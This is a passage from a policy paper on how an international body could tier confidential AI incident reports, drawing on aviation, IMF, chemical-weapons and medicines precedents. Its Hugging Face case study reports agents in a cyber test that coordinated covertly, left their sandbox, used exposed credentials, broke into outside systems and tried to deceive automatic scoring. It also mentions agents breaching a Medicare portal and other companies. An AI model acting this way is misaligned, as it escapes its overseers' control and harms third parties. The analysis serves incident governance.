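The American Aviation Safety Reporting System has succeeded even though reporting to it is voluntary. It was set up in response to a crash near Washington in December 1974 that killed 92 people. The space agency NASA has run it since 1976 on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation. NASA removes names from the reports before anyone else sees them.

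The FAA rewards people for reporting by waiving penalties. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and files a report within ten days, the FAA will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence, even if it learns of the violation some other way. Many pilots file reports as insurance against these penalties. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years. In the model, the waiver makes B largest for a pilot who expects to be caught.

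The system received about 400 reports a month in its early years and close to 100,000 a year by the late 2010s. Air traffic also grew, online forms replaced paper and airlines began forwarding reports from their own programmes, so the increase does not measure trust. GAIN Working Group E cites earlier research finding that the number of reports depended on publicity, politics and the incentives people thought they had. The system has offered both confidentiality and the waiver almost from the start, so the figures cannot show how many reports it would have received with only one of them.

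Having NASA run the aviation reporting system probably helped too. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, call the system the "gold standard" for voluntary reporting and attribute much of its trust to the fact that NASA does not regulate airlines. Pilots can report to NASA without writing to the office that issues their licences. An international body holding AI incident reports would have the same advantage if it had no power to punish, but reports would first go to a national coordinator, which might be part of a regulator.

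### From pilots to AI companies

The aviation evidence applies best to the first step in reporting, when an employee decides whether to tell anyone. An engineer who left a password in a log file has much the same fears as an air traffic controller who let two aircraft come too close. Protecting employees from dismissal and prosecution might well lead them to tell their company about more of these mistakes.

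The evidence is weaker for the next step, when the company decides whether to tell an authority. A pilot mainly fears losing a licence, which the FAA can promise not to take away. A company also fears lawsuits, lost customers and competitors learning about its systems, and no regulator can promise to prevent all of those. A company can also have lawyers review every report, so it may respond more closely than a pilot would to the terms of protection.

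Research on AI developers' incentives still relies mostly on analogy. Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries, from dams to medicines, but did not measure how AI developers behave. They conclude that a single system rarely works well for both safety learning and punishment. Companies would have little reason to report voluntarily to a regulator that might fine them for what they wrote.

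The purpose of AI incident reports is not settled yet. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the reports could serve as documentation, help engineers reproduce an incident, or supply material for audits and liability claims. A company asked to report before anyone has chosen among these uses cannot estimate the risk of reporting, and a cautious lawyer would assume that the report will be used in a liability claim.

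Wei and Heim found that by November 2025 China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI. A company that must already report an incident at home gives up less by sharing the same report abroad, because its own government already knows about it. Confidentiality would therefore help a voluntary international scheme most with near misses and other events that no national law covers.

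Denmark's law also let pilots and controllers report each other's mistakes. According to SKYbrary, if a pilot reported a controller's mistake, the controller kept immunity by reporting the same event. Pilots and controllers therefore both had a reason to file within the 72 hours, in case the other did. An AI scheme could likewise require the hospital group and the developer each to file a report to be protected. The developer would then have to consider that the hospital group might report the agent's behaviour even if the developer didn't.

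Overlapping sources can work even without such a rule. An estimated 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States reached the FAA's reporting systems, according to a study Wei and Heim cite in the longer version of their paper. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed, and air traffic staff supplied 7% of reports. A failed safeguard inside an AI company might be visible only to the team that built it, whereas several people can see the dent left by a bird strike. Additional reporters would therefore help more with incidents at an AI company's customers than with those inside the company.

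### South Africa and the Omicron variant

Governments that report an incident risk retaliation from those who read the report, a risk that pilots mostly do not face. On 24 November 2021 South Africa reported a new coronavirus variant, later named Omicron, to the World Health Organization (WHO). Britain announced a ban on flights from six southern African countries the next day, and the United States and the European Union's members soon imposed restrictions too. The Dutch health institute then found the variant in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa's report. But the American restrictions covered eight southern African countries and no European ones. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for being good at detecting variants.

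This case violates an assumption of the model. The bans fell on the country that reported first, and a government that had waited for someone else to announce the variant might have suffered less, which would make S negative. The variant was spreading, so q was close to 1. In the model, a high chance of detection encourages countries to report, but if S is negative, it would encourage them to delay.

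Keeping the report from the public would hardly have helped South Africa, because the governments that imposed the bans would have been among its confidential readers. South Africa needed limits on how those governments could respond. Under WHO rules, it had to notify, and other states were supposed to justify restrictions that went beyond the WHO's advice, but governments imposed the bans anyway. If a state reported a runaway AI agent in one of its data centres, other members could similarly block traffic from its cloud companies.

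The bans show that reporting can harm the country that does it, but not that countries report less as a result. South African scientists publicly reported two more Omicron variants the following April. A single case cannot settle the question, though, and nobody can count the governments that kept quiet because of the bans.

### Returns under the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention offers a longer record of what states do when their reports are closed to the public by default. The treaty has no inspection system, but its members exchange yearly returns, called confidence-building measures (CBMs), on subjects including high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual disease outbreaks and vaccine plants. All member governments can read the returns, but the public can read one only if the state that filed it agrees, as *CBM statistics* (2024) from the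 United Nations disarmament office (UNODA) explains.

Although members of the Biological Weapons Convention can restrict access to their returns, no more than half filed one in any year before 2021, according to Shearer, Potter and colleagues in *BWC confidence-building measures*. They counted 104 returns for 2023, of which 31 were public. CBW Events (2025), which follows the treaty's meetings, counts 106 for 2023 and 113 for 2024. The number of returns has risen steadily for about a decade, but the choice between restricted and public returns did not change over that time, so it cannot explain the rise.

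Shearer and colleagues interviewed 53 officials and independent experts to find out what discourages states from reporting. One barrier was the work of gathering information that may be spread over several ministries, universities and companies. Another was disagreement over whether states have to file at all. The founding documents call the measures "politically binding", which some governments take to mean obligatory and others optional. Many interviewees also doubted that anyone made much use of the returns.

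These answers probably understate the importance of secrecy. Of the 23 interviews with national delegations, 17 were with states that filed regularly and only one was with a state that had never filed. Regular filers know how tedious the forms are, but they are poorly placed to explain why another government will not disclose anything. Interviewees also thought that states were unlikely to include anything incriminating, or anything that others could not already find out, so a restricted return can apparently be as uninformative as a public one.

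The first return takes by far the most effort. Of the 128 states that had filed one by 2020, 88 filed in at least half of the following years. Japan led a proposal to let newcomers start with a single form and add others later. An AI holding body could likewise accept a one-page account of an incident as a first report. It should also be wary of adding questions, since delegates at a later meeting expected a greater burden to reduce the number of returns, according to CBW Events.

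Secrecy has also made the returns less useful. States file in any of six languages, and the treaty's small secretariat has neither the money nor the mandate to analyse what they send. A new automatic translation service handles only public returns because it relies on outside software. Independent researchers who might analyse the confidential returns for free cannot see them. In the model's terms, the restriction lowers both λ and B, and a government that sees no benefit has little reason to file.

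Belgium and the United States deal with this by filing two versions, one public and one restricted. Several delegations suggested letting every state restrict part of a return and publish the rest. This would be a small version of a tiered report, and it might make a good deal of harmless material public. Interviewees told Shearer and colleagues that some governments may not know their returns are restricted, because an official made the choice years ago and nobody has looked at it since.

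These returns are mainly routine declarations, and only the form on unusual outbreaks resembles an incident report. A government describing its vaccine plants has less to hide than one explaining an AI failure, so confidentiality could matter more for AI incident reports than for these returns. Still, a holding body that promised confidentiality but required a long form and made no visible use of the results could get a similar response.

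### Candour in published IMF reports

States and companies can also hold back by leaving the important part out of a report, and counting reports won't reveal this. The best evidence on this comes from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Its staff visit member countries, usually every year, and write a report on each economy for the Executive Board, which represents the member governments. The IMF kept these reports confidential until 1999 and now publishes nearly all of them. Visits take place whether or not the report will be public, so any effect of publication should appear in the reports' contents.

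*Transparency Policy*, Mannathoko's background study for the IMF's evaluation office, collects the evidence up to 2011. In 2002 IMF staff compared 117 published reports with 97 unpublished ones and found little difference in their coverage of sensitive subjects. But they checked only whether a report mentioned a subject, not how frankly it discussed it. A report that called a banking system "broadly sound, with pockets of vulnerability" would have counted the same as one that named the failing bank.

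Surveys of mission chiefs, the officials who lead the visits, found more of an effect. In 2005, over a quarter of 73 respondents said they had withheld information or significantly diluted messages on important issues because they expected publication. In 2008, 40% said that expecting publication constrained them to some degree, and by 2011 half said so. These are self-reports, and mission chiefs who resented the policy may have been more likely to respond.

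In a 2007 evaluation, some government officials also admitted withholding data from IMF staff or avoiding certain topics because they feared the staff would publish the information or give it to the Executive Board. The Board is a restricted readership, roughly equivalent to the readers of a member-only report, but these officials still considered it too wide. Originators of AI incident reports could likewise withhold information from a holding body if they trust its staff but not every member government.

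Governments still received candid advice from the IMF. In 2008, 44% of the governments that responded said that IMF staff had given them franker messages separately from the report. A government could therefore learn what the IMF thought of its policies, but other members could not. This would be a serious loss for an AI scheme, because reports are shared so that others can learn from them.

Countries that borrow from the IMF can also put especially sensitive commitments in a confidential "side letter", which Board members read from numbered copies and return at the end of the meeting. Countries sent only 20 such letters between 2002 and 2009. The IMF accepts them only when publication would directly damage a programme, so the low number may reflect strict rules more than low demand. It at least suggests that a highly restricted tier can remain rarely used if someone checks the reasons for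 using it.

More recent surveys are more favourable to publication. In the IMF's *2024 Review of the Fund's Transparency Policy and Open Archives Policy*, 80% of responding mission chiefs agreed that the current policy protects staff candour and independence, but 48% said that sensitive subjects could constrain a candid report. The same proportion of responding governments thought that political sensitivity might have led to softer reports. Only 74 of the 190 government offices surveyed responded. The questions also differ from those in the earlier surveys, so the figures do not show whether candour has improved.

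IMF staff write the reports. The governments under review can ask for corrections, and for deletions on limited grounds such as the risk of upsetting markets, but they cannot choose the wording. An AI company reporting its own failure would write the report itself. If a holding body published company reports in full, companies may therefore soften them at least as much as IMF staff admitted to softening theirs.

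### When publicity brings in more reports

The most serious objection to confidentiality is that it can protect those who perform badly or do not report. In the mid-2000s, 13 of 34 European states reported air traffic incidents irregularly or had not reported since 2001, and a confidentiality policy kept outsiders from seeing any individual state's safety record. Although there was good reason to protect controllers' names, there was much less reason to hide whether a government was doing what it had agreed to do.

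Publicity can also make it harder for a company to hide an incident, because customers, researchers and journalists who know what earlier AI failures looked like are more likely to recognize the next one. A closed system loses some of this outside detection, even if it makes companies more willing to report the incidents they know about.

A company also has less to gain from staying silent about an incident when it knows that outsiders, such as its customers, can report it, even if the company's own reports would become public. Wei and Heim cite evidence that product safety improves when users and other members of the public can report to regulators, especially if the regulators can act on what they learn. California's AI law includes a hotline for public reports.

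Recent behaviour by AI companies fits this argument, though it is weak evidence. OpenAI's misalignment disclosures in September 2026 came two months after the Hugging Face break-in. When an agent enters another organization's systems, the victim has its own logs and can report the incident itself, so q is high and publishing first is sensible. This does not show that companies will be equally open about failures that leave no outside victim.

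Companies have contributed little to existing public databases of AI incidents. Wei and Heim report that most of the leading contributors to the AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from anyone, come from civil society. They think such databases often lack the information needed to draw safety lessons. Companies may be avoiding publicity, but they also have no duty to contribute and get little in return, so a confidential database with the same terms might not receive more reports.

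The default seems to matter a great deal, even where governments can refuse publication. The IMF publishes a country's report unless the government objects, and says it has published about 96–98% of its Board documents in recent years. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, a return stays restricted unless the government chooses otherwise, and about 30% were public in 2023. The comparison is rough, because some IMF loans depend on consent to publication and economic data are less sensitive than biodefence. But if some governments leave returns restricted only because nobody has revisited the choice, publishing by default would make those returns public with little harm to anyone.

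A scheme can also publish who reports without publishing what they report. The United Nations lists the states that have filed returns under the Biological Weapons Convention, including those whose returns are restricted. GAIN Working Group E suggests that organizations publish each department's contribution rate to show staff that their colleagues trust the system, but warns that this could turn into a monthly reporting quota. A body holding AI incident reports could name the member states that reported each year but not how many reports each sent. This would reveal which governments never reported, without making those that reported often look more dangerous than their neighbours.

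## Setting the tiers and sorting a report into them

Every restriction keeps a report from someone who could have learned from it, so a holding body needs a way to limit secrecy to the details that could do harm. A workable procedure has five steps:

1. List the harms that disclosure could do.
2. Rule out embarrassment as a reason for secrecy.
3. Set up the fewest tiers that prevent those harms.
4. Assign each field of a report to a tier, rather than the report as a whole.
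5. Record a reason and a review date for each restricted field.

The founders of a scheme would take the first three steps once, and staff would repeat the last two for every report.

### Harms that justify a restriction

Five harms cover most of what an AI incident report could do in the wrong hands.

| Harm | Test for a single field | When the danger usually ends |
|---|---|---|
| Help to attackers | Could a reader use this detail to cause the same failure on purpose? | When the maker has repaired the flaw and most users have installed the repair |
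| Loss of trade secrets | Would a competitor otherwise have to work or pay for this? | When the method is out of date or already public |
| Damage to state security | Would this expose a defence or intelligence capability? | Often only the state concerned can tell |
| Exposure of personal data | Could a reader identify a patient, customer or employee? | Rarely within the person's lifetime |
| Damage to an open investigation | Could someone use this to destroy evidence or agree on a story? | When the investigators close the case |

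In the invented hospital case, the agent's full log meets several of these tests because it could help a thief, reveal how the developer instructs its agents and contain employees' names. The month of the incident meets none of them, so it can be public unless it helps readers identify the hospital group.

Embarrassment must not be a reason to restrict a report, because almost every account of a failure embarrasses somebody. If it counted, an originator could restrict almost any report, and the parts it most wanted to hide would often be the most instructive, such as a warning that staff ignored. A 2009 US executive order similarly forbids officials to classify information to prevent embarrassment or to conceal lawbreaking or administrative error.

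Under this rule, an originator that fears bad publicity may file fewer reports, as Danish pilots apparently did after 1997. Removing names can reduce this problem, because the public can learn that a company ignored three alarms without learning which company it was. This still satisfies the rule, which only stops the originator from hiding the alarms.

Companies will probably also present embarrassment as commercial harm. A developer might argue, perhaps correctly, that customers will leave if they read about a failure. But they would be leaving because of the failure, and no competitor would have gained a method or a design. The trade secrets test should therefore be based on what a competitor could do with the information rather than how much money the company could lose.

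Some material should not be in any tier. If a report contains a working password, the holding body should send it to whoever can cancel it and delete its own copy. Images of child sexual abuse are harder to handle because merely possessing them can be a crime, so the holding body needs to tell people on its reporting form not to attach them. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found guidance on such images in only one.

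### Few tiers and many fields

Two tiers are worth having only if different people would read them. Attack details and trade secrets can share the restricted technical annex, since both need a short list of named readers. The lists will differ, though. The maker of the payment software, for example, needs to see the flaw in it but not the developer's training methods. Giving each entry its own list of readers solves this without another tier. If each harm had its own tier, staff would argue over where to put a log that contains both attack details and trade secrets.

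The three tiers used for the hospital case are therefore probably enough. Secrets whose release would damage a state's security are an exception, because many governments would not send them to an international body under any label. It is more realistic to let the national coordinator leave such secrets out of the report and mark the gap.

Sorting by field requires a form with suitable fields. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier proposal for five standard components of a report: the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organizations affected, and the surrounding context. The first two could nearly always be public. "Technical data" is too broad to sort as one field, because it would include both the model's name and the full log.

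Longpre and colleagues found that existing forms have between 7 and 53 fields. Developers told them that to fix a problem they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and the location, but most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text. Free text also takes a lot of work to classify, because someone has to read it and remove the sensitive sentences by hand. But longer forms discourage reporting, so it may be better for staff at the holding body to divide up a short account than to ask a hospital to fill in 53 fields.

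For each restricted field, the record should name the harm that disclosure could cause and explain how it could happen. Labeling the field "sensitive" is not enough. For the location of the password in the hospital case, an adequate entry might be: "Member-only. A thief could search other organizations' log files for passwords. Review in 60 days, after coordinators have warned organizations that run payment agents." This settles much of the earlier dilemma over that detail, because the organizations most at risk get the warning first and have time to search their logs before everybody else can have it.

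A review date also guards against restrictions that last only because people forget about them, as may be the case for some returns under the Biological Weapons Convention. If the date passes and nobody gives a new reason for the restriction, the field should move to a more open tier.

### The chemical weapons levels

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical plants and weapons stores under an international treaty, grades information by the damage a leak could do. Its confidentiality policy has three levels (OPCW, 2017).

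| Level | Effect of unauthorized disclosure | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | "Prejudicial" to the treaty or to the interests of a state, company or person | Routine confidential correspondence; general reports on inspections |
| Protected | May cause "substantial damage" to them | Unpublished information about production processes; inspection reports |
| Highly Protected | Would cause "serious damage", including to national security or commercial secrecy | Samples; plant diagrams; detailed customer lists |

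The most useful idea here for AI is to decide who receives information separately from its level. The level sets how carefully people must protect the information, and access depends on what each reader needs to know. Member states must get the data they need to check one another's compliance, however high its level. An AI scheme could similarly guarantee that every member receives some facts, such as which model was involved, even if a company considers them sensitive.

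The criteria are weaker. The difference between "substantial" and "serious" damage is a matter of opinion, and the policy lists states' own declarations as an example at all three levels, depending on how sensitive the state considers them. "Prejudicial to the interests" of a company could include simple embarrassment. The policy forbids states from using confidentiality to conceal a breach of the treaty, but an AI company can fail badly without breaking any rule, so an AI scheme would need a broader ban.

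The OPCW also shows how secrecy can become permanent. The treaty's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* calls for criteria that ensure the "justified durability" of secrecy. But under the policy, a restriction has no time limit if the state gives no end date. Even declassified information stays closed until the organization approves its release in a separate procedure.

### Access by type of reader in European medicine

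The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which regulates medicines for the European Union, runs EudraVigilance, a database of suspected side effects. The agency gives each type of reader a different view of the same reports. According to EMA's *Access to EudraVigilance data*, a company can see a defined set of data fields for medicines it is authorized to sell in the European Economic Area. Academic researchers can apply for more extensive access than the public has.

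Under originator control, the developer in the hospital case might never see a report that the hospital group filed. A rule like the EMA's would solve this problem by letting the developer, but not its competitors, read specified fields of every report about its own models, whoever filed it. The developer could then repair the agent for all its customers.

However, setting access by type of reader becomes complicated. The scheme had six groups of readers in 2017, and EMA's 79-page *European Medicines Agency policy on access to EudraVigilance data* (2025) added a seventh, for sponsors of clinical trials. Programming access rules for each field is worthwhile for side-effect reports because they follow a standard format and arrive in large numbers. A new AI body might receive a few dozen reports a year, all written differently. It could start with one special rule, for developers reading reports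 about their own models, and add others if readers ask for them.

### The Traffic Light Protocol

Cybersecurity teams use a much simpler scheme, the Traffic Light Protocol. The sender puts a colour on a message to show how far the recipient may pass it on. Version 2.0, which FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, published in 2022, has four colours:

- **Red:** only the individual recipients may have the information.
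- **Amber:** recipients may share it within their organization and with its clients, if those people need to know. A stricter form of amber excludes the clients.
- **Green:** recipients may share it within their community, but not through public channels.
- **Clear:** anyone may have it.

People can learn these labels in minutes and apply them in seconds, which suits an urgent warning. The labels also specify what recipients may do next, which damage levels do not. A national coordinator who receives a report marked "Highly Protected" knows to keep it secure but not whether they may share it with the national health service.

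The protocol gives a short criterion for each colour. Senders may use red, for example, when nobody can act on the information without significant risk to the privacy, reputation or operations of the organizations involved. Because reputation counts, a company could choose red to avoid embarrassment. The colours have no expiry date and there is no appeal, so a recipient who wants to share more widely has to ask the sender. The protocol works best among people who know one another, and governments would need to redefine some of its terms to use it between themselves. If a coordinator received an amber report, for example, a government's "clients" could mean a few ministries or every business in the country.

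An AI holding body could adopt the OPCW's separation of sensitivity from readership, give developers EMA-style access to reports on their own products, and mark each field with a colour to show recipients how widely they may share it. It would need new damage criteria, because none of the three schemes has a test that reliably excludes embarrassment.

### Who decides the tier

The originator of a report usually knows best what harm a detail could do if disclosed. A hospital group knows whether a password in its report still works, and a developer knows whether a competitor could learn anything from its logs. Letting originators choose the tier also reassures them before they file. The OPCW lets states classify whatever they supply, much as the 1983 nuclear guidelines did. But an originator benefits from restricting a report, while most of the harm falls on people who never learn what it contained.

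If the holding body assigns the tiers, similar details are more likely to end up in the same tier, because its staff can compare reports from many countries and have no failure of their own to hide. But they may not know that a flaw is still unfixed, and a mistake could expose thousands of users. Originators also cannot be sure which tier the staff will choose, so they may remove anything doubtful before filing. Some government officials admitted doing this with the IMF.

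It is probably best to let the originator choose the tier and let others challenge it. The originator proposes a tier and a reason for each field, and the proposal takes effect at once, so the information stays protected during a dispute. Staff at the holding body, or any member state that can read the field, may then object. The OPCW has part of this arrangement. Its senior staff and states that have received an item can ask for a different level, but nobody can change the level of a state's information without that state's written consent, which it can refuse without a good reason.

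Reviewers need some power beyond making requests, but not so much that originators stop filing reports. A reviewer could overrule the originator when its reason for keeping a field closed is not one of the five harms, or when the danger has passed. If the two disagree about a real danger, the reviewer could ask for a less detailed version for the more open tier. If the originator refuses, the field stays closed, with a note that the reviewer disagreed.

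OpenAI accepted a mild form of this after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organizations, examine its records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but that the researchers, who had seen what was removed, could put a statement at the top about whether the cuts mattered. They wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

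Such a reviewer needs to see everything and be free to criticize. OpenAI at first gave the team about 285 selected agent transcripts. After the team noted gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a set of 1,196, which led them to significantly expand and revise their report. They also acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. Reviewers appointed by the holding body would depend less on a company's goodwill.

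An incident can also involve several companies, and the one that files the report should not control the others' information. Each company should be able to ask to restrict only facts about itself. The hospital group could then ask to protect its network plan, but neither it nor the developer could hide the other's errors.

### Over-classification

Over-classification means putting information in a more closed tier than its dangers justify. It happens even when nobody has anything to hide, because restricting is the safer choice for an official, who may lose a job for opening a dangerous field in a report but will rarely get into trouble for closing a harmless one.

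Over-classification means fewer people learn from the report, and it can also weaken the protection of real secrets. If half of all useful information is in the annex, engineers will need access to it to do their work, and the list of readers will grow. Readers who keep finding harmless material there may also become careless with the rest.

A rising share of fields in the annex is one sign. Suppose it goes from 15% to 30% in two years. Incidents may simply have become more dangerous, so staff should check whether severity has risen too and whether the increase comes from many originators or only two or three. Other signs are easier to interpret:

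- Originators give the same reason, word for word, for unrelated fields.
- Reviews almost never move anything to a more open tier.
- The annex contains facts that newspapers have already printed.

The most direct check for over-classification is to sort a sample again. Reviewers draw 100 annex fields at random and assign each to a tier without seeing the originator's reason. If they put 40 in a more open tier than the originator did, the best estimate is that 40% of the annex is over-classified, give or take about ten percentage points. Repeating this every year would show whether that share is falling. The holding body could publish the result and privately tell each originator how its own choices compared.

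Making the annex slightly inconvenient to use also helps. The IMF does this with its confidential side letters. A holding body could require a senior official's signature and a specific reason for each annex entry, but let staff assign fields to the open tiers without either.

Staff also need a rule for doubtful cases. The more open tier is the better default for most fields, since the likely damage is small. The annex is the better default for attack details, with a review after a few weeks, because an attack method can't be withdrawn once it is published and a short delay does limited harm to people who have already received a warning.

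### Sorting the Hugging Face case

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they exchanged messages through a shared software service, found a way onto the internet and used login details that other people had left exposed there. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's technical report. Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents using the message board and about 700 taking part in the attack.

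Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI identified its own models as the cause, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Fortune (2026) reports that on 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report and the outside researchers published 91 pages.

The table sorts the main contents of both reports as if OpenAI had filed them in confidence. The last column shows what the published versions disclosed.

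| Content | Tier | Reason for restriction and when to review it | Did the public get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agents did in outline, to whom and when | Public summary | None | Yes |
| Warnings that staff missed or did not act on | Public summary | None; embarrassment does not count | Yes |
| Likely causes and planned changes | Public summary | None | Yes |
| Which Hugging Face systems the agents reached and what they took | Member-only report | Help to attackers, until Hugging Face has secured the systems | Yes, in detail |
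| The name of another company whose service the agents used | Member-only report | Help to attackers, until the exposed account is secure | No; OpenAI called it "Organization 1" |
| The software flaws and the steps for exploiting them | Restricted technical annex | Help to attackers, until users have installed repairs | Yes, in detail |
| Full transcripts of the agents' work | Restricted technical annex | Help to attackers and loss of trade secrets; review yearly | Short excerpts only |
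| How OpenAI trained the research model and how much work each agent could do | Restricted technical annex | Loss of trade secrets, until the methods are out of date | In part |
| Working passwords and keys | None | The owners cancel them and the holding body deletes its copies | No |

The missed warnings are probably the most embarrassing part of the case. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent use an improvised message board and reach the internet without permission. On 27 June staff traced suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July they found that agents had taken administrator control of the shared service and took it offline. Tests resumed two days later. Axios put these failures in the headline of its report, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Other developers can use these facts to check whether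 their own staff would have stopped the test.

The software flaws show why restrictions need review dates. In early July a description of them could have helped anyone attack other companies that used the same service. OpenAI reported the flaws to the service's maker, JFrog, and helped it check the repairs. By late August OpenAI was willing to publish the methods in considerable detail. The table's entry for the flaws is more cautious, because a repair protects only the users who have installed it. That entry may be too cautious, and a reviewer could fairly challenge it.

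"Organization 1" is harder to place in a tier. According to OpenAI, its systems were not breached. The agents used one customer's account, whose login details were already exposed. Once that account is secure, the remaining reason for hiding the name seems to be embarrassment, which is not a valid reason. But the company did little or nothing wrong, and naming it would add very little to what readers can learn from the incident. Removing the name as an identifying detail would be better than broadening the definition of an attack risk to cover it.

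The investigators also removed secret details from passages while keeping their meaning. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 verbatim quotations in the public version, and the investigators included others as marked paraphrases. They also replaced exact amounts with phrases such as "very large budget left". Staff sorting an incident report could try paraphrasing passages or replacing exact amounts before they decide to withhold a whole field.

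OpenAI wrote that the agents were looking for solutions to their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of them wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could deceive it. A developer who accepted the first explanation might just hide the answers better, while one who accepted the second would also protect the scoring system. The public summary should contain both explanations, because neither is dangerous to publish and either one alone would give readers an incomplete picture of the agents' motives.

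Of the five entries that the table restricts, OpenAI published two in detail and parts of two others. Hugging Face had already published its own technical account in July, as Fortune (2026) reported. Much of this disclosure was voluntary. California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but EU rules do not require companies to share lessons routinely across the industry.

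OpenAI's example weakens some claims that AI incident reports have to be secret. If another company wants to restrict a list of missed alarms or a description of a repaired flaw, a reviewer can ask why disclosure would be more dangerous in its case than in OpenAI's. The comparison is less helpful for trade secrets, which OpenAI mostly kept, and for unrepaired flaws.

It also doesn't show that companies will publish if left alone. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. Google took almost two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies, and did so only when a newspaper asked. Even in the Hugging Face case, the EU's AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an inquiry.

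OpenAI also limited what the outside researchers could investigate. It excluded the earlier incidents during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems and the quality of the company's response. The researchers' statement about redactions covers only what OpenAI cut from their report, not what they could not examine. Tier rules cannot reveal such omissions, so a holding body should use its form to ask originators which periods, systems and questions their account leaves out.

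## Deciding who reads member-only reports and technical annexes

A field in the member-only report is only as secure as the members keep it. The hospital group's report might reach nine governments under one set of rules and 193 under another, and its annex might go to three engineers or to an intelligence service. A scheme's founders must decide which governments can join, what each must give in return, and which companies and researchers may also read the member-only reports. For the annex, they must also decide whether anyone except the originator should hold a copy.

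### Which governments belong

The case for admitting every UN member is that AI agents make the same mistakes everywhere. An agent that looks for passwords in old log files will do so in any country where a company deploys it, and a government outside the scheme cannot warn its hospitals about it. Wide membership would also give the body that holds the reports some standing with governments that had no part in designing it.

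The main drawback of giving more members access is the risk of leaks. In the earlier model of the reporting decision, each member state had an independent 1% chance of leaking a given report. With that invented figure, the chance that at least one member leaks it is about 9% with nine members, the number of countries that signed the Paris Declaration. It is 18% with 20 members, the number that backed Finland's call, and 86% with all 193 UN member states. Some governments are more careless than others, and one unreliable member could account for most of the risk, so who the members are probably matters more than how many there are.

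A small group of governments that already trust one another could start sooner and would receive franker reports, but it would exclude most users of AI. A middle course would admit any state that meets published conditions, such as having a national coordinator, a law exempting foreign reports from domestic disclosure requests, and a record of who has opened each report. The body holding the reports could suspend a member that leaks them. Published conditions are easier to defend than a vote on which governments are friendly, but a government can pass the required law and still give the reports to its intelligence services.

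Access is hardest to decide when member states are rivals. The United States and China have most of the frontier developers, and their planned alert channel suggests that each wants some warnings from the other. But since September 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about them. An American company that disclosed a flaw to a Chinese developer might reasonably expect the Chinese state to know about it within two days. The US government also has a formal process for deciding whether to tell a maker about a flaw or keep it for intelligence work.

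Rival states could still share access to the member-only report. In the hospital case, a Chinese official would learn from it which model was involved, what the agent did and how long the payment check was off. That information would be useful to a Chinese hospital but of little use to a spy. An originator should, however, be able to stop a particular state from reading the technical annex. It should not be able to do the same with member-only reports, because each report would then have a different set of readers and some governments would never know what had been withheld from them.

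Non-members sometimes need a report too. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident calls for international coordination, a lesser alert to other countries, or neither. Gomez, Harré and colleagues applied the criteria to ten incidents and found that five called for coordination and two for an alert. One of the alerts concerned a platform for AI agents that had exposed its database. The exposure had done little harm, but the harm could have been severe if someone had exploited it. A government whose companies used that platform would need to know, even if it was not a member. The framework does not cover who may read a report, but a holding body could use similar criteria to decide when to send a non-member the facts it needs to protect itself.

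### Reciprocity and countries that only use AI

Under a reciprocity rule, only governments that submit incident reports may read member-only ones. This stops governments from learning about other countries' failures while hiding their own, and it gives a hesitant ministry a reason to report. The nuclear reporting system has a milder version, in which observers without reactors promise to report if they ever build one.

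A strict version would be unfair to small countries. Suppose that a near miss like the hospital group's happens once a year for every 500 hospitals that run payment agents. A country with 5,000 such hospitals would have about ten to report each year. A country with 50 would have one every ten years on average, and a 74% chance of having none in a given three-year period. If the scheme cut off members that had filed nothing for three years, it would probably cut off this country even if its hospitals reported every near miss. The country could keep its access by filing trivial reports, but that would waste everybody's time.

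It would be fairer to ask for effort. Each year a national coordinator could file either a report or a signed statement that it had asked the country's main users of AI and found nothing to report. Some of those statements would be false, but filing a false statement is riskier than staying silent, because a newspaper or another country's report may later contradict it.

Reciprocity also has to appeal to the countries that build frontier models, since they would be sharing the most information. In return, they could learn how their models behave abroad. A developer has records of its own service, but it may not see what an agent did inside a customer's payment system in another country. Reports from countries that only use AI would supply this information, so those countries have more to offer than their lack of developers suggests.

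Strict reciprocity suits AI developers better than it suits states. Every large developer has incidents to report, so one that reads its competitors' reports without filing any is taking advantage of them. The hospital group has no incidents to report, and it should be able to read a warning about payment agents without having had one first.

### One store with several views: VigiBase

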